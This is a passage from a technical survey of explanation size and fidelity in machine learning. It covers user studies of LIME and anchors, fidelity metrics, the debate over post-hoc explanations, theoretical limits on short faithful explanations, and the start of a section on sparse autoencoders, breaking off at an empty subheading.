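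Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do. Participants could answer "I don't know", so the study measured coverage as *Nothing Else Matters* defines it, which is how often people think they can predict the model. LIME explanations had at most five terms and anchors had one to five conditions, so the two were similar in size.

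| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One LIME | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two LIME | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

The "correct" columns cover only the cases that people answered. After one explanation of the income model, people with LIME answered roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly. People with an anchor answered 43% correctly and none incorrectly. An anchor would suit someone who can look up the unanswered cases, but someone who has to guess every time might prefer LIME.

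After a second explanation of the income model, people with LIME were slightly more precise than people with anchors and answered more often, but they took 38 seconds per prediction, compared with about 11 for people with anchors. In another test, on a system that answers questions about images, people with anchors were right 93% and 99% of the time on two images, compared with 58% and 76% for people with LIME. The groups were small, so modest differences could be due to chance.

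An anchor can be long. One applicant in the income data had a 57% predicted probability of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to the applicant's details reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, occupation and education. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases, although people could still apply it too widely.

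### Measured fidelity

LIME's test of fidelity used a single size limit, so it doesn't show how fidelity changes with the limit. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and restricted the models to at most ten features for any review so that they knew which features each prediction depended on. When LIME's explanations were also limited to ten features (K = 10), they included over 90% of those features on average.

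This limit was easy to meet because the explanation had room for every feature the model used. The metric, recall, also doesn't depend on the weights, so an explanation could list all the right words with the wrong signs and still score 100%. Adding irrelevant words wouldn't lower its score either.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) gives full curves of fidelity against size for models that give each item several labels, such as the topics of an email. White's method, FLEX, fits a weighted sum for each label and keeps the k largest weights. White measures fidelity by AUC, the probability that the surrogate scores a random item to which the model assigned the label above a random item to which it did not. FLEX's fidelity rises steadily with k, and White reports that it matches or beats that of separate decision trees and lasso sums once k reaches a modest size.

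The comparison favours FLEX, because White fitted and scored it on the same data but scored its competitors on data they hadn't seen. With no limit on k, FLEX's AUC was at least 0.90 for all 30 combinations of dataset and model, but AUC only measures ranking. For a nearest-neighbour model of protein functions, FLEX had an AUC of 0.956 and found every label the model had assigned, but its precision was 0.245, meaning that about three-quarters of the labels it assigned were ones the model had not assigned.

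In the worked example, the surrogate that explains more variance can match fewer of the model's decisions. Suppose the bank approves scores above −0.5, so the model approves three of the eight possible applicants. The two-term sum 3x₁ + 2x₂ matches the model's decision for seven of the eight. Adding x₃ raises the variance explained from 72% to 78%, but the longer sum matches only six decisions. With a cut-off of 3, both sums match all eight.

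Variance explained also depends on how much the model's output varies. If the bank explains the scores of applicants with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 separately, using only x₁ in each formula, the mean squared error is 1 in both groups. But x₁ explains 96% of the variance where x₂ = 1 and only 50% where x₂ = −1, because scores in the second group are much closer together.

Other definitions of fidelity compare different things again:

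- Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that researchers mostly judge global surrogates by the difference in predictive performance between surrogate and model. Two models that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on up to 20% of cases.
- *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the mean squared error for numerical outputs and a distance between probabilities for classes. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.6, the decisions match but the distance is about 0.07.
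- *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) compares the rates at which the two outputs change. A surrogate whose output is always 100 too high would have a gap of zero.

A fidelity of 0.95 in one study is comparable to 0.95 in another only if both studies use the same metric on the same inputs.

A surrogate may score well on a suitable metric and still miss what makes the model worth having. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers, and measured fidelity by the variance explained. Some surrogates had high fidelity but lost the networks' accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than linear models trained on it directly. A network may outperform a linear model because of a small part of its behaviour, and a short surrogate can miss that part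 with little loss of fidelity.

### Whether the loss is acceptable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an approximate explanation isn't good enough, at least when decisions seriously affect people's lives. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model.

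A surrogate can match its model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer for turning any forest of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, so the bank's 400 trees have an exact one-tree equivalent. This hardly weakens Rudin's argument, because that tree may still be far too large for a person to follow. If it were small enough, the bank could use it to make lending decisions in place of the forest.

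The step from a 10% error rate to no trust at all is more doubtful. Anyone who can run the model, including the bank, can check whether a particular applicant is among the 10% by comparing the model's output with the surrogate's. But if the two agree on the applicant's current data, they may still disagree when the data change. In the worked example, 3x₁ + 2x₂ matches every decision at a cut-off of 3, yet it gives the wrong effect of x₂ on every applicant's score.

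Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend nonlinearly on age and not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

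Rudin wants to apply size limits to the model itself, so that readers see the actual decision procedure and no fidelity is lost. Any loss would then be in accuracy, and she argues that this loss is often negligible for data with meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. In predicting reoffending, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* restates her policy proposal, under which nobody could use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

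Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that scientists constantly learn from simplified models they know to be false in some respects. On this view, an explanation needs to be true only within stated limits, a standard Oh calls bounded factivity. Users should know where the explanation departs from the model and test the predictions they draw from it. Oh adds that a simple model is also an imperfect approximation, though of the world rather than of another model, so people who accept one kind of approximation have no general reason to reject the other.

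Oh defends using post-hoc explanations in scientific research, and the main example shows why they are easier to defend there. Klein and colleagues used explanations of a model that detects type 2 diabetes in pancreatic tissue to look for possible signs of the disease. They then measured one candidate, the distance between fat cells and the clusters that produce insulin, and confirmed statistically that it was smaller in patients. They only needed the explanations to suggest something worth testing. An unfaithful explanation might have wasted their time, but the later measurements would probably have exposed the mistake.

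An applicant who gets a refusal letter has no such follow-up test. The comparison with simple models is also weaker here. A small tree that the bank uses to decide on loans may be wrong about who will repay, but it still shows the true reason for a refusal, whereas a surrogate can be wrong about both. Oh also concedes that the paper gives no measurable criteria for bounded factivity, so it can't be used to decide how much loss of fidelity is too much.

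LIME's experiments with people support Oh's general point that an imperfect explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. (There was no control group, so a second look at the photographs may explain part of the change.)

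In another experiment, people used explanations to compare the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with one trained on cleaned data. The cleaned classifier was less accurate on the original test posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). People were better at picking the cleaned classifier with LIME than with a crude method that removes influential words until the prediction changes, but they did well with both. An explanation apparently doesn't have to be very faithful to reveal a serious fault. Showing that a model has no serious faults is much harder, because the explanation may leave them out.

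### High-fidelity explanations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a faithful explanation can be designed to hide a model's fault. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide who gets bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and the facts they most often wanted it to use were prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

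Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They wrote three rule-based explanations of it and showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of the explanations.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9% |
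| Race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of those four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations differed by less than two percentage points in fidelity, but trust in the same model ranged from 10% to 88%. The participants were students, not judges, and each group had only about ten people. Even so, the differences in trust are far too large for such small gaps in fidelity to explain. In their written reasons, the students also mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

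Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that when features are correlated, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use none of the model's features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The two agree on every real case. They would differ if someone moved x₂ alone across zero, but a fidelity test on real cases never does that.

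A size limit makes such a choice easier to hide. If an explanation may contain only a few features, leaving out race looks like ordinary simplification, and a developer can pick the most reassuring of several explanations with similar fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore the model from different angles, for example by asking how it treats each race. When six other students did this, only one trusted the model. An auditor could also rerun the model, changing only a person's race.

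### What to tell the reader about the loss

Beyond the fidelity estimate that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) asks developers to report how they defined the neighbourhood, how many test cases had an acceptable local fit, where local and global explanations disagree, and where the global one is unreliable. For an auditor, a bank should add:

- the fidelity metric, and the inputs on which the bank measured it
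- separate figures for groups such as applicants under 25, since Subhash and colleagues point out that explanations can be more accurate for some groups than for others
- how much fidelity one or two more terms would have added
- any features that the model uses and the explanation omits, especially protected ones such as race
- whether other explanations of the same size had similar fidelity but used different features.

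An applicant doesn't need most of this, and it would fill much of a short letter. They mainly need to know whether the explanation matches the model in their own case and whether the changes it suggests would work. The bank can check both by running the model before sending the letter.

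## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

The fidelity losses in the previous section came from particular models and surrogates, so a better surrogate might have avoided some of them. Several researchers have tried to prove limits that no explanation could avoid. Some of their theorems are correct but weaker than they sound, and a few published claims are false as stated.

### A simpler explanation differs somewhere

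Rao measures the size of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The central result is the complexity gap theorem. If

$$K_U(g) < K_U(f) - c$$

for a constant c that depends only on the choice of computer, then there is at least one input on which the explanation g and the model f give different outputs.

The proof takes three lines. Suppose g and f agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So f couldn't be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption. (The argument works without the constant c.)

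The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, because Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function, not of how it is written. Under other measures, an explanation can be smaller than the model and still exact. For example, a single leaf can replace the earlier tree that always answers "grant".

The theorem doesn't limit how often g and f differ. Suppose a bank describes applicants by 30 yes-or-no facts, which allows about 1.07 billion different applicants. Its model follows a short rule, with exceptions for a randomly chosen 1% of them. Describing a typical set of exceptions takes about

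$$H(0.01) \times 2^{30} \approx 0.081 \times 1.07 \text{ billion} \approx 87 \text{ million bits}$$

where H is the binary entropy:

$$H(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$$

The short rule is therefore about 87 million bits simpler than the model, yet it has a fidelity of 0.99 if all applicants are equally likely. Conversely, a second model that swaps "grant" and "refuse" has almost the same complexity as the first but gives the opposite decision for every applicant.

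### Zero error on the inputs that occur

Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has a worst-case error and an expected error above zero. The claim about expected error fails when the data don't cover every possible input.

Suppose the bank's model follows a short rule for adults and a random-looking table for people under 18, who can't apply for loans. An explanation that uses the short rule for everyone is far simpler than the model. It still has zero expected error, because it differs from the model only on inputs that never occur.

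Rao tries to rule this out by replacing f with a model f′ that matches f on the data and does something simple elsewhere. Rao then argues that f′ plus a list of corrections would be a shorter description of f than the shortest possible one, a contradiction. But the corrections here are the whole table for under-18s, which can take up nearly all of the model's length, so there is no contradiction.

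Developers usually measure fidelity on inputs that occur in practice, so a short explanation can get a perfect score even if the model is very complicated on other inputs. Suppose a bank lends only to adults, and a short explanation matches its lending model for all of them. The complexity gap theorem still applies, so the explanation and the model differ for some applicants under 18. Nobody would notice the difference unless the bank began lending to 17-year-olds or an auditor tested made-up applicants.

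### Random decision tables

To get a limit that allows for some errors, Rao considers models whose decisions are completely random. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible applicants, and a random model's decisions are like 2ⁿ coin tosses. For n = 10, the decisions form a table of 1,024 bits. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 of these tables can be compressed to an exact description under 1,014 bits.

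Rao claims that for most random models, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For n = 10, that would cover explanations of up to about 1,014 bits, less an unspecified constant. The proof has two steps:

1. A fixed explanation agrees with a random table on about half of its entries. The probability that it agrees on at least three-quarters is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), which for n = 10 is about 2⁻¹⁸⁵.
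2. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits. The probability that any of them agrees on three-quarters of the entries is therefore at most 2^(k+1) × 2⁻¹⁸⁵.

This argument works for k = 150, where the probability is at most 2⁻³⁴. But for k = 1,000 it gives an upper limit of 2⁸¹⁶, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. In general, the argument supports the claim only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. Rao's proof assumes that the small factor in step 1 outweighs the number of explanations in step 2, but the factor's exponent is less than a fifth as large.

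A better proof couldn't rescue the claim, because there are explanations that break it. Take a list of 600 of the 1,024 decisions and add one bit for the more common decision among the other 424. Someone who uses the list where it applies and the common decision elsewhere is wrong about at most 212 applicants, or 21%. This takes 601 bits and a short fixed program. (For n = 10 the unspecified constant might matter, but the same construction works in larger tables, where it doesn't.)

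Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with approximate storage, gives the approximate length that a typical random table requires:

$$\text{bits} \approx 2^n \times \big(1 - H(\delta)\big)$$

where δ is the share of decisions that may be wrong. For n = 10 the figures are:

| Share of decisions wrong | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 |
| 5% | 731 |
| 10% | 544 |
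| 25% | 193 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 50% | 0 |

The formula is exact only in the limit of very large tables, so a table of this size would need slightly more. Even so, accepting an error rate of 25% cuts the length by about four-fifths.

A 193-bit explanation of this kind would be useless to an applicant. It would be a number giving one table's position in a list of roughly 2¹⁹³ tables, and the applicant would need a computer to reconstruct the list. The partial table of 600 decisions is three times as long but much easier to use.

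Trained models are also less random than these tables. The 7-billion-weight model from earlier sections is stored in 28 billion bits. A table of decisions for 35 yes-or-no facts has 34 billion entries, so a model of that size couldn't reproduce a typical random one. The result for random tables therefore can't apply to the model once there are 35 or more such facts, though the model may still be hard to explain.

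### Smooth models

Many models take numbers as inputs, and their outputs change gradually as the inputs change. A model is L-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Rao gives upper and lower limits on the explanation size such a model requires. The upper limit is sound for a model with a fixed number of features, but the lower limit is not.

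To find the upper limit, Rao scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, divides the inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. Suppose L is 1 and the explanation must be within 0.1 of the model everywhere. With two features, an 8-by-8 grid of 64 cells is enough. With ten features, the same method uses 16 cells along each feature, or about 1.1 trillion in total. A table of that size is enough, but a particular model may have a much shorter explanation.

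The lower limit is meant to show that the growth is unavoidable. For d features, Rao claims that every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least about

$$\frac{L}{2^{k/d}}$$

for any L-Lipschitz model. A model that always outputs 0.5 is a counterexample. It is L-Lipschitz for every L, and a very short program reproduces it without error.

The proof has two errors. The Lipschitz condition gives an upper bound on how much the output can change within a region, but the proof uses it as a lower bound. The proof also assumes that a short program can divide the inputs into only a limited number of regions, with a constant output in each. But the program "output the first feature" is very short and has infinitely many different outputs. It also perfectly explains the model f(x) = x₁, which changes as fast as the condition allows when L is 1.

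At least some smooth models need very long explanations. Dividing each of ten features into four intervals gives a grid of 1,048,576 cells. Suppose a model's output is zero except for a small bump in the middle of each cell, which goes either up or down by 0.125. These bumps satisfy the condition with L = 1. An explanation that is within 0.1 of the model everywhere determines the direction of every bump, so no two of these models can share one. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such models, so at least one needs an explanation of 1,048,576 bits or more.

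Rao also argues that local explanations are much shorter, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the permitted error. This is true when r is at most δ/L, because the output can't change by more than δ and a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof describes a program that finds the small region an input belongs to and returns the right output for it, but leaves out the space needed to store those outputs. A large neighbourhood can contain as many bumps as the grid above.

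A short explanation that is faithful for nearly identical inputs may not help the reader much. For example, "For applicants almost identical to you, the probability of refusal is about 0.62" can be accurate to within 0.1, but the applicant can't learn from it what would change the decision.

Data with many features often lie close to a set with far fewer dimensions, because the features are related. Rao also shows that if an explanation only has to cover that set, the number of cells grows with the smaller dimension. In Rao's example, 1,000-dimensional data lie close to a 10-dimensional set, so the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. Even then, ten cells along each of ten dimensions make 10 billion cells. The proof assumes a smooth model, which rules out models with a sharp cut-off between "grant" and "refuse".

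Rao also draws the practical conclusion that beyond some size, each extra bit reduces the error by less than the one before. The theorem behind this is trivially true, because once the limit reaches K_U(f), the model itself qualifies as an explanation, so the error is zero and extra bits can't reduce it. Below that size, later additions can reduce the error by more than earlier ones, as in the example above where the first feature reduced it by 10 and the second by 50.

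### What regulators can require

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, negligible error and explanations that humans can interpret. Regulators would therefore have to restrict the complexity of models, tolerate some error, or accept explanations that people can't understand.

The proof relies on the result that a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. The explanation's worst-case error is therefore at least the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For a model that answers yes or no, one mistake counts as the maximum error, even if it affects one applicant in a billion. For a model that outputs probabilities, two different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the lower limit is zero. This lower limit doesn't depend on the model's complexity, although Rao states that the error becomes substantial as the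 model gets more complex.

The random tables support the weaker claim that no regulator can promise that every possible model will have a short explanation with an error rate below, say, 25%. A bank's model could still have one, as the model with 87 million bits of exceptions does.

Let κ_f(δ) be the length of the shortest explanation of f with an error of at most δ. Rao also makes the more careful point that a rule demanding an error of at most δ and a length of at most k is impossible to meet if k is below κ_f(δ). This is true by definition, but a regulator would need to know κ_f(δ) to apply it, and no general method can compute κ_f(δ).

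### Models that produce complex outputs

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that accounts for how well the model performs. Their theorem covers models with random outputs, such as language models. It requires the explanation to be completely faithful, meaning that a program can recover every output probability from it.

For an input x and an output y, let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Let e be a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x, with a length of |e| bits. The theorem is

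$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + |e| + 2\log_2(|e| + 1) \;\ge\; K_U(y \mid x) + c$$

where K_U(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The first term is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is low when the model gives the output a high probability. The constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output, and it is negative in their proof, so it weakens the limit slightly.

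The proof builds a program that outputs y:

1. The explanation makes it possible to calculate the probability of every output.
2. A standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding uses these probabilities to give each output its own code. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals as long as the probabilities, and identifies an output by a number inside its interval. A probable output has a long interval, so it needs few digits. The code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits.
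3. A program can therefore store the explanation and the code for y, and decode the two into y. The logarithmic term in the theorem covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
4. This program can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces y from x.

If the shortest program for a particular answer is 10,000 bits long and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the explanation needs roughly 7,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters of plain text.

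The theorem, when averaged over the inputs and outputs that occur in practice, leads to what Suzuki and Wang call a quadrilemma, meaning that four conditions can't all hold: the task has complex outputs, the model performs well, its explanation is short enough to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful. They think people will usually have to give up complete faithfulness, because the task is fixed and people want a good model and an explanation they can understand. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete.

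The limit is much weaker than that conclusion suggests. A program can always produce y by storing it in full, so K_U(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. The theorem therefore can't show that an explanation for one input has to be much longer than the model's output. Someone who can read a 500-word answer can presumably read an explanation of about the same length. A complete explanation of a large language model may well have to be far longer, but this inequality doesn't prove it.

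The theorem becomes stronger for a global explanation if x is a long list of inputs and y is the list of outputs. Suppose a model can correctly give the customer number of any of a million people, and each number is ten random digits. One number contains about 33 bits, so the theorem sets almost no minimum length for explaining a single answer. For the whole list, the minimum is about 33 million bits. Any completely faithful explanation has to contain the customer numbers in some form, because they can't be worked out from the questions.

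Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but their theorem holds for every model, including a surrogate. A 3.3-million-bit surrogate for the customer-number model can't store much more than a tenth of the numbers, so its outputs for the rest are guesses.

### The same theorem for a yes-or-no classifier

A loan model has only two outputs, "grant" and "refuse". A few bits are enough to specify either one, so K_U(y | x) is at most a few bits for every applicant. The inequality holds even if the explanation is empty, so it sets no limit on explanations of single decisions.

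The limit can apply again when there is a list of applicants. If a model reproduces all 1,024 decisions in a random table, its list of outputs has a complexity of about 1,024 bits, so a completely faithful explanation has to be about that long, as in the earlier result for random tables.

Real loans are partly unpredictable, which again weakens the limit. Suppose each of a million loans has a 10% chance of default that doesn't depend on anything the bank knows. The list of defaults has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, and even the best possible model's log-perplexity on it is about the same. These cancel out, so the theorem sets no minimum length for the explanation. This is correct, because the best model is simply "10% for everyone". Suzuki and Wang point out more generally that a limit based on entropy, the average unpredictability of the outputs, wouldn't restrict the explanation at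 all. Their theorem restricts explanations only when the outputs are complex but a good model can still predict them, as with the customer numbers.

They also show why they don't use the complexity of the true probabilities instead. A simple set of probabilities can be changed by moving a tiny amount from a common output to one extremely complicated output. An exact description of the new probabilities must then be long, because it has to identify the complicated output. But a model that ignores the change performs almost as well and has a short, completely faithful explanation.

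Suzuki and Wang's theorem uses a quantity that nobody can compute. They hypothesize that language tasks are complex in the sense the theorem requires. Their evidence is that computers couldn't generate text well before large language models.

### Approximating a model with a decision tree

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study explanations that are allowed some errors. The model gives yes-or-no answers, and the explanation is a decision tree that uses only questions of a chosen simple type. They study how deep the tree must be to disagree with the model on at most a share ε of inputs.

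The simple questions must have a bounded VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the questions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For questions of the form "which side of this straight line is the point on?", it is three. Under this condition, exactly one of three things is true for any model and any type of question:

- For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets below a certain error.
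- Trees can get as close to the model as anyone wants under every distribution, but no formula based on ε alone can say how deep they need to be.
- There is a fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every ε above zero.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate these cases with a model that outputs "yes" for points inside a ball and "no" for points outside it. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and we can set its radius to 1.

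Suppose the questions can only be about a point's height. The centre of the disc and a point two units to its right have the same height, so every tree gives them the same answer. If half of the inputs are at each of these points, every tree is wrong on half of the inputs.

If the questions can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disc with a polygon. An octagon whose sides touch the circle is wrong on about 1.9% of inputs spread evenly over a square with sides of length 3, but on about 38% of inputs spread evenly over a narrow ring between radius 0.99 and 1.01. As the ring gets narrower, the error of any octagon approaches 50%. A polygon with more sides would help, but a still narrower ring would require even more sides, so no depth is enough for this model under every distribution of inputs.

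In the third case, no inputs fall in a gap around the disc. If the gap runs from radius 1 to 1.1, the octagon's boundary lies entirely within it, since the corners are at about 1.08. The octagon then makes no mistakes, however the inputs are distributed elsewhere. If the gap is only 0.01 wide, the polygon needs 23 sides to achieve this.

Surprisingly, the theorem allows no case between the second and third. If any formula in ε guarantees a sufficient depth, however fast it grows as ε shrinks, then a constant depth is also enough. This holds even if the formula applies only below some error that depends on the distribution.

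The proof uses ideas from boosting, a way of combining many weak predictors into a strong one. In outline, suppose trees of some fixed depth can always get the error down to 25%, whatever the distribution. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some random mixture of such trees is right about 75% of the time on each input. Because the questions are simple, a fixed number of trees drawn from the mixture is enough for the majority to be right. A single larger tree can combine all of their questions and output the majority vote. Its depth depends on the model and the type of question, but not on ε or the distribution.

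If the questions have unbounded VC dimension, the required depth may grow, but only in proportion to log(1/ε). Bressan and colleagues also extend the three cases to other measures of complexity, such as circuit size.

A tree of constant depth can still be too deep to read. With 20 features and a gap of 0.1 around the ball, a solid with flat sides needs more than 30 million sides to fit in the gap, because each side can cut off only a tiny part of the outer sphere and together they must cut off all of it. A tree that checked the sides one after another would have millions of questions on its longest path. A better organised tree might be much shallower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be shallow enough for anyone to follow.

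The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the tree, which may differ for each distribution and each ε. A model in the second case may still be easy to explain to the people who need an explanation. The octagon is 98% faithful on the evenly spread inputs, and a bank with a stable population of applicants might never encounter the narrow ring.

### One simple explanation for every input

*Trade-off between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that explanations that work by removing features, as SHAP does, can't always be interpretable, efficient and consistent at once. An explanation is interpretable if it belongs to a class of simple functions, efficient if it matches the model's output for the input it explains, and consistent if it stays the same for different inputs.

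A single explanation that matches the model on every input computes the same function as the model. So if the model is outside the class of simple functions, the explanation must be too.

The model from the previous section shows the choices:

$$f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 2x_1x_2$$

Suppose only weighted sums of the three features count as interpretable. The separate formulas for x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 are weighted sums and match the model exactly, but the explanation changes from one group to the other. The bank could instead use 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ for everyone, which is always off by 2. Or it could show f itself, which isn't a weighted sum of the features.

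As Suzuki and Wang point out, someone has to specify the class of interpretable functions before the theorem can apply. If the bank decides that applicants can understand one product of two features, f is in the class and the conflict disappears. The theorem also doesn't measure how far an explanation must depart from any of the three properties.

### Whether an explanation narrows down the possible models

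An explanation can be accurate and still leave the reader with almost no idea how the model behaves. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the reader should still consider possible. Whether it does depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

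Suppose an explanation gives the rate at which a model's output changes with each feature for one applicant. If the reader knows that the model is a weighted sum, these rates are its weights, and only the constant is missing. If the reader knows only that the output changes smoothly, the output for other applicants, even very similar ones, could be almost anything. Günther and colleagues find that such explanations aren't informative about differentiable functions in general.

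They reach the same conclusion about SHAP values and anchors when the model could be any decision tree. For example, suppose an anchor gives the correct rule that the model refuses at least 95% of applicants with an income below 900. An auditor picks 50 different applicants with incomes in that range. If there are enough possible applicants, a large tree could grant loans to all 50 by treating each one as an exception, and the exceptions would still make up less than 5% of the group. The rule is therefore consistent with any pattern of decisions for those 50 people.

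This is a demanding standard. If the 50 applicants are a random sample, the auditor can reasonably expect the model to refuse most of them. But the auditor can't be sure what the model will decide for a particular applicant, and a developer could treat a few people differently without making the rule false.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on additive contributions raises a similar problem, since the same SHAP value can go with opposite behaviour near an input. In both cases, the reader needs a guarantee about the model, which shortening the explanation doesn't provide. The guarantee could be a limit on the depth of the model's trees or on how quickly its output can change.

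### What each result assumes

These results use different measures of size and different standards of fidelity, so they can't be combined into a single limit.

| Result | Size | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, complexity gap | Kolmogorov complexity | Exact | Every possible input |
| Random tables, corrected | Kolmogorov complexity | Share of wrong decisions | Every input, all equally likely |
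| Suzuki and Wang | Length in bits | Exact probabilities | One input, or a list treated as one |
| Bressan and colleagues | Depth of a decision tree | Any error above zero | Any distribution of inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Membership of a chosen simple class | Exact for the input explained | One explanation for all inputs |
| Günther and colleagues | No limit | Whether it narrows down the possible models | Usually one input and its surroundings |

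Theorems that require an explanation to agree exactly with the model don't apply to a bank that can tolerate 95% fidelity. The results that allow errors concern random models or the worst-case distribution of applicants, and the bank's own model may be much easier to explain on its actual applicants.

None of the theorems gives the size of the shortest explanation that would reach 95% for a particular trained model. The bank can get an upper limit by finding a surrogate that reaches 95% on its applicants. A lower limit is harder to get, because the bank has to show that no shorter explanation would work. For weighted sums, it could use the integer programming described earlier, measuring fidelity by squared error. If the solver proves that no sum of five features gets the error low enough, the bank needs a sixth feature, a different form of explanation or a smaller group of applicants to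 explain.

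## Size limits in explanations of a network's internal workings

A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features, as Rudin argued about COMPAS. Some researchers therefore try to explain the calculation inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Size is a problem here too, because the full calculation is too long for anyone to follow and a shortened version leaves something out.

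### Features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

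A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations in more readable units, called features. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up a fixed pattern d_i for each active feature:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The full set of patterns is called the dictionary. People label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at texts in which it is active.

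A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular task. Its nodes may be features, neurons or larger components, and its edges are the connections between them. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* presents a method that finds circuits by removing edges instead of whole components. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the method found circuits with less than half as many edges as those found by earlier methods.

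The usual measure of size for a sparse autoencoder is L₀, the average number of active features per token. To measure fidelity, researchers can put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The prediction error is called the loss, and the share of it recovered is

$$\frac{\text{loss without the activations} - \text{loss with } \hat{x}}{\text{loss without the activations} - \text{original loss}}$$

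As with feature lists, the autoencoder's score depends on the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the rebuilt activations is 3.2, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 10. The autoencoder then recovers 97% of the loss. If replacing the activations with their averages instead raises the loss only to 5, the same autoencoder recovers 90%.

For a circuit, researchers count the edges and measure how well the model still does the task when they switch off everything outside the circuit. This score also depends on how they switch those parts off.

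### What the count of active features leaves out

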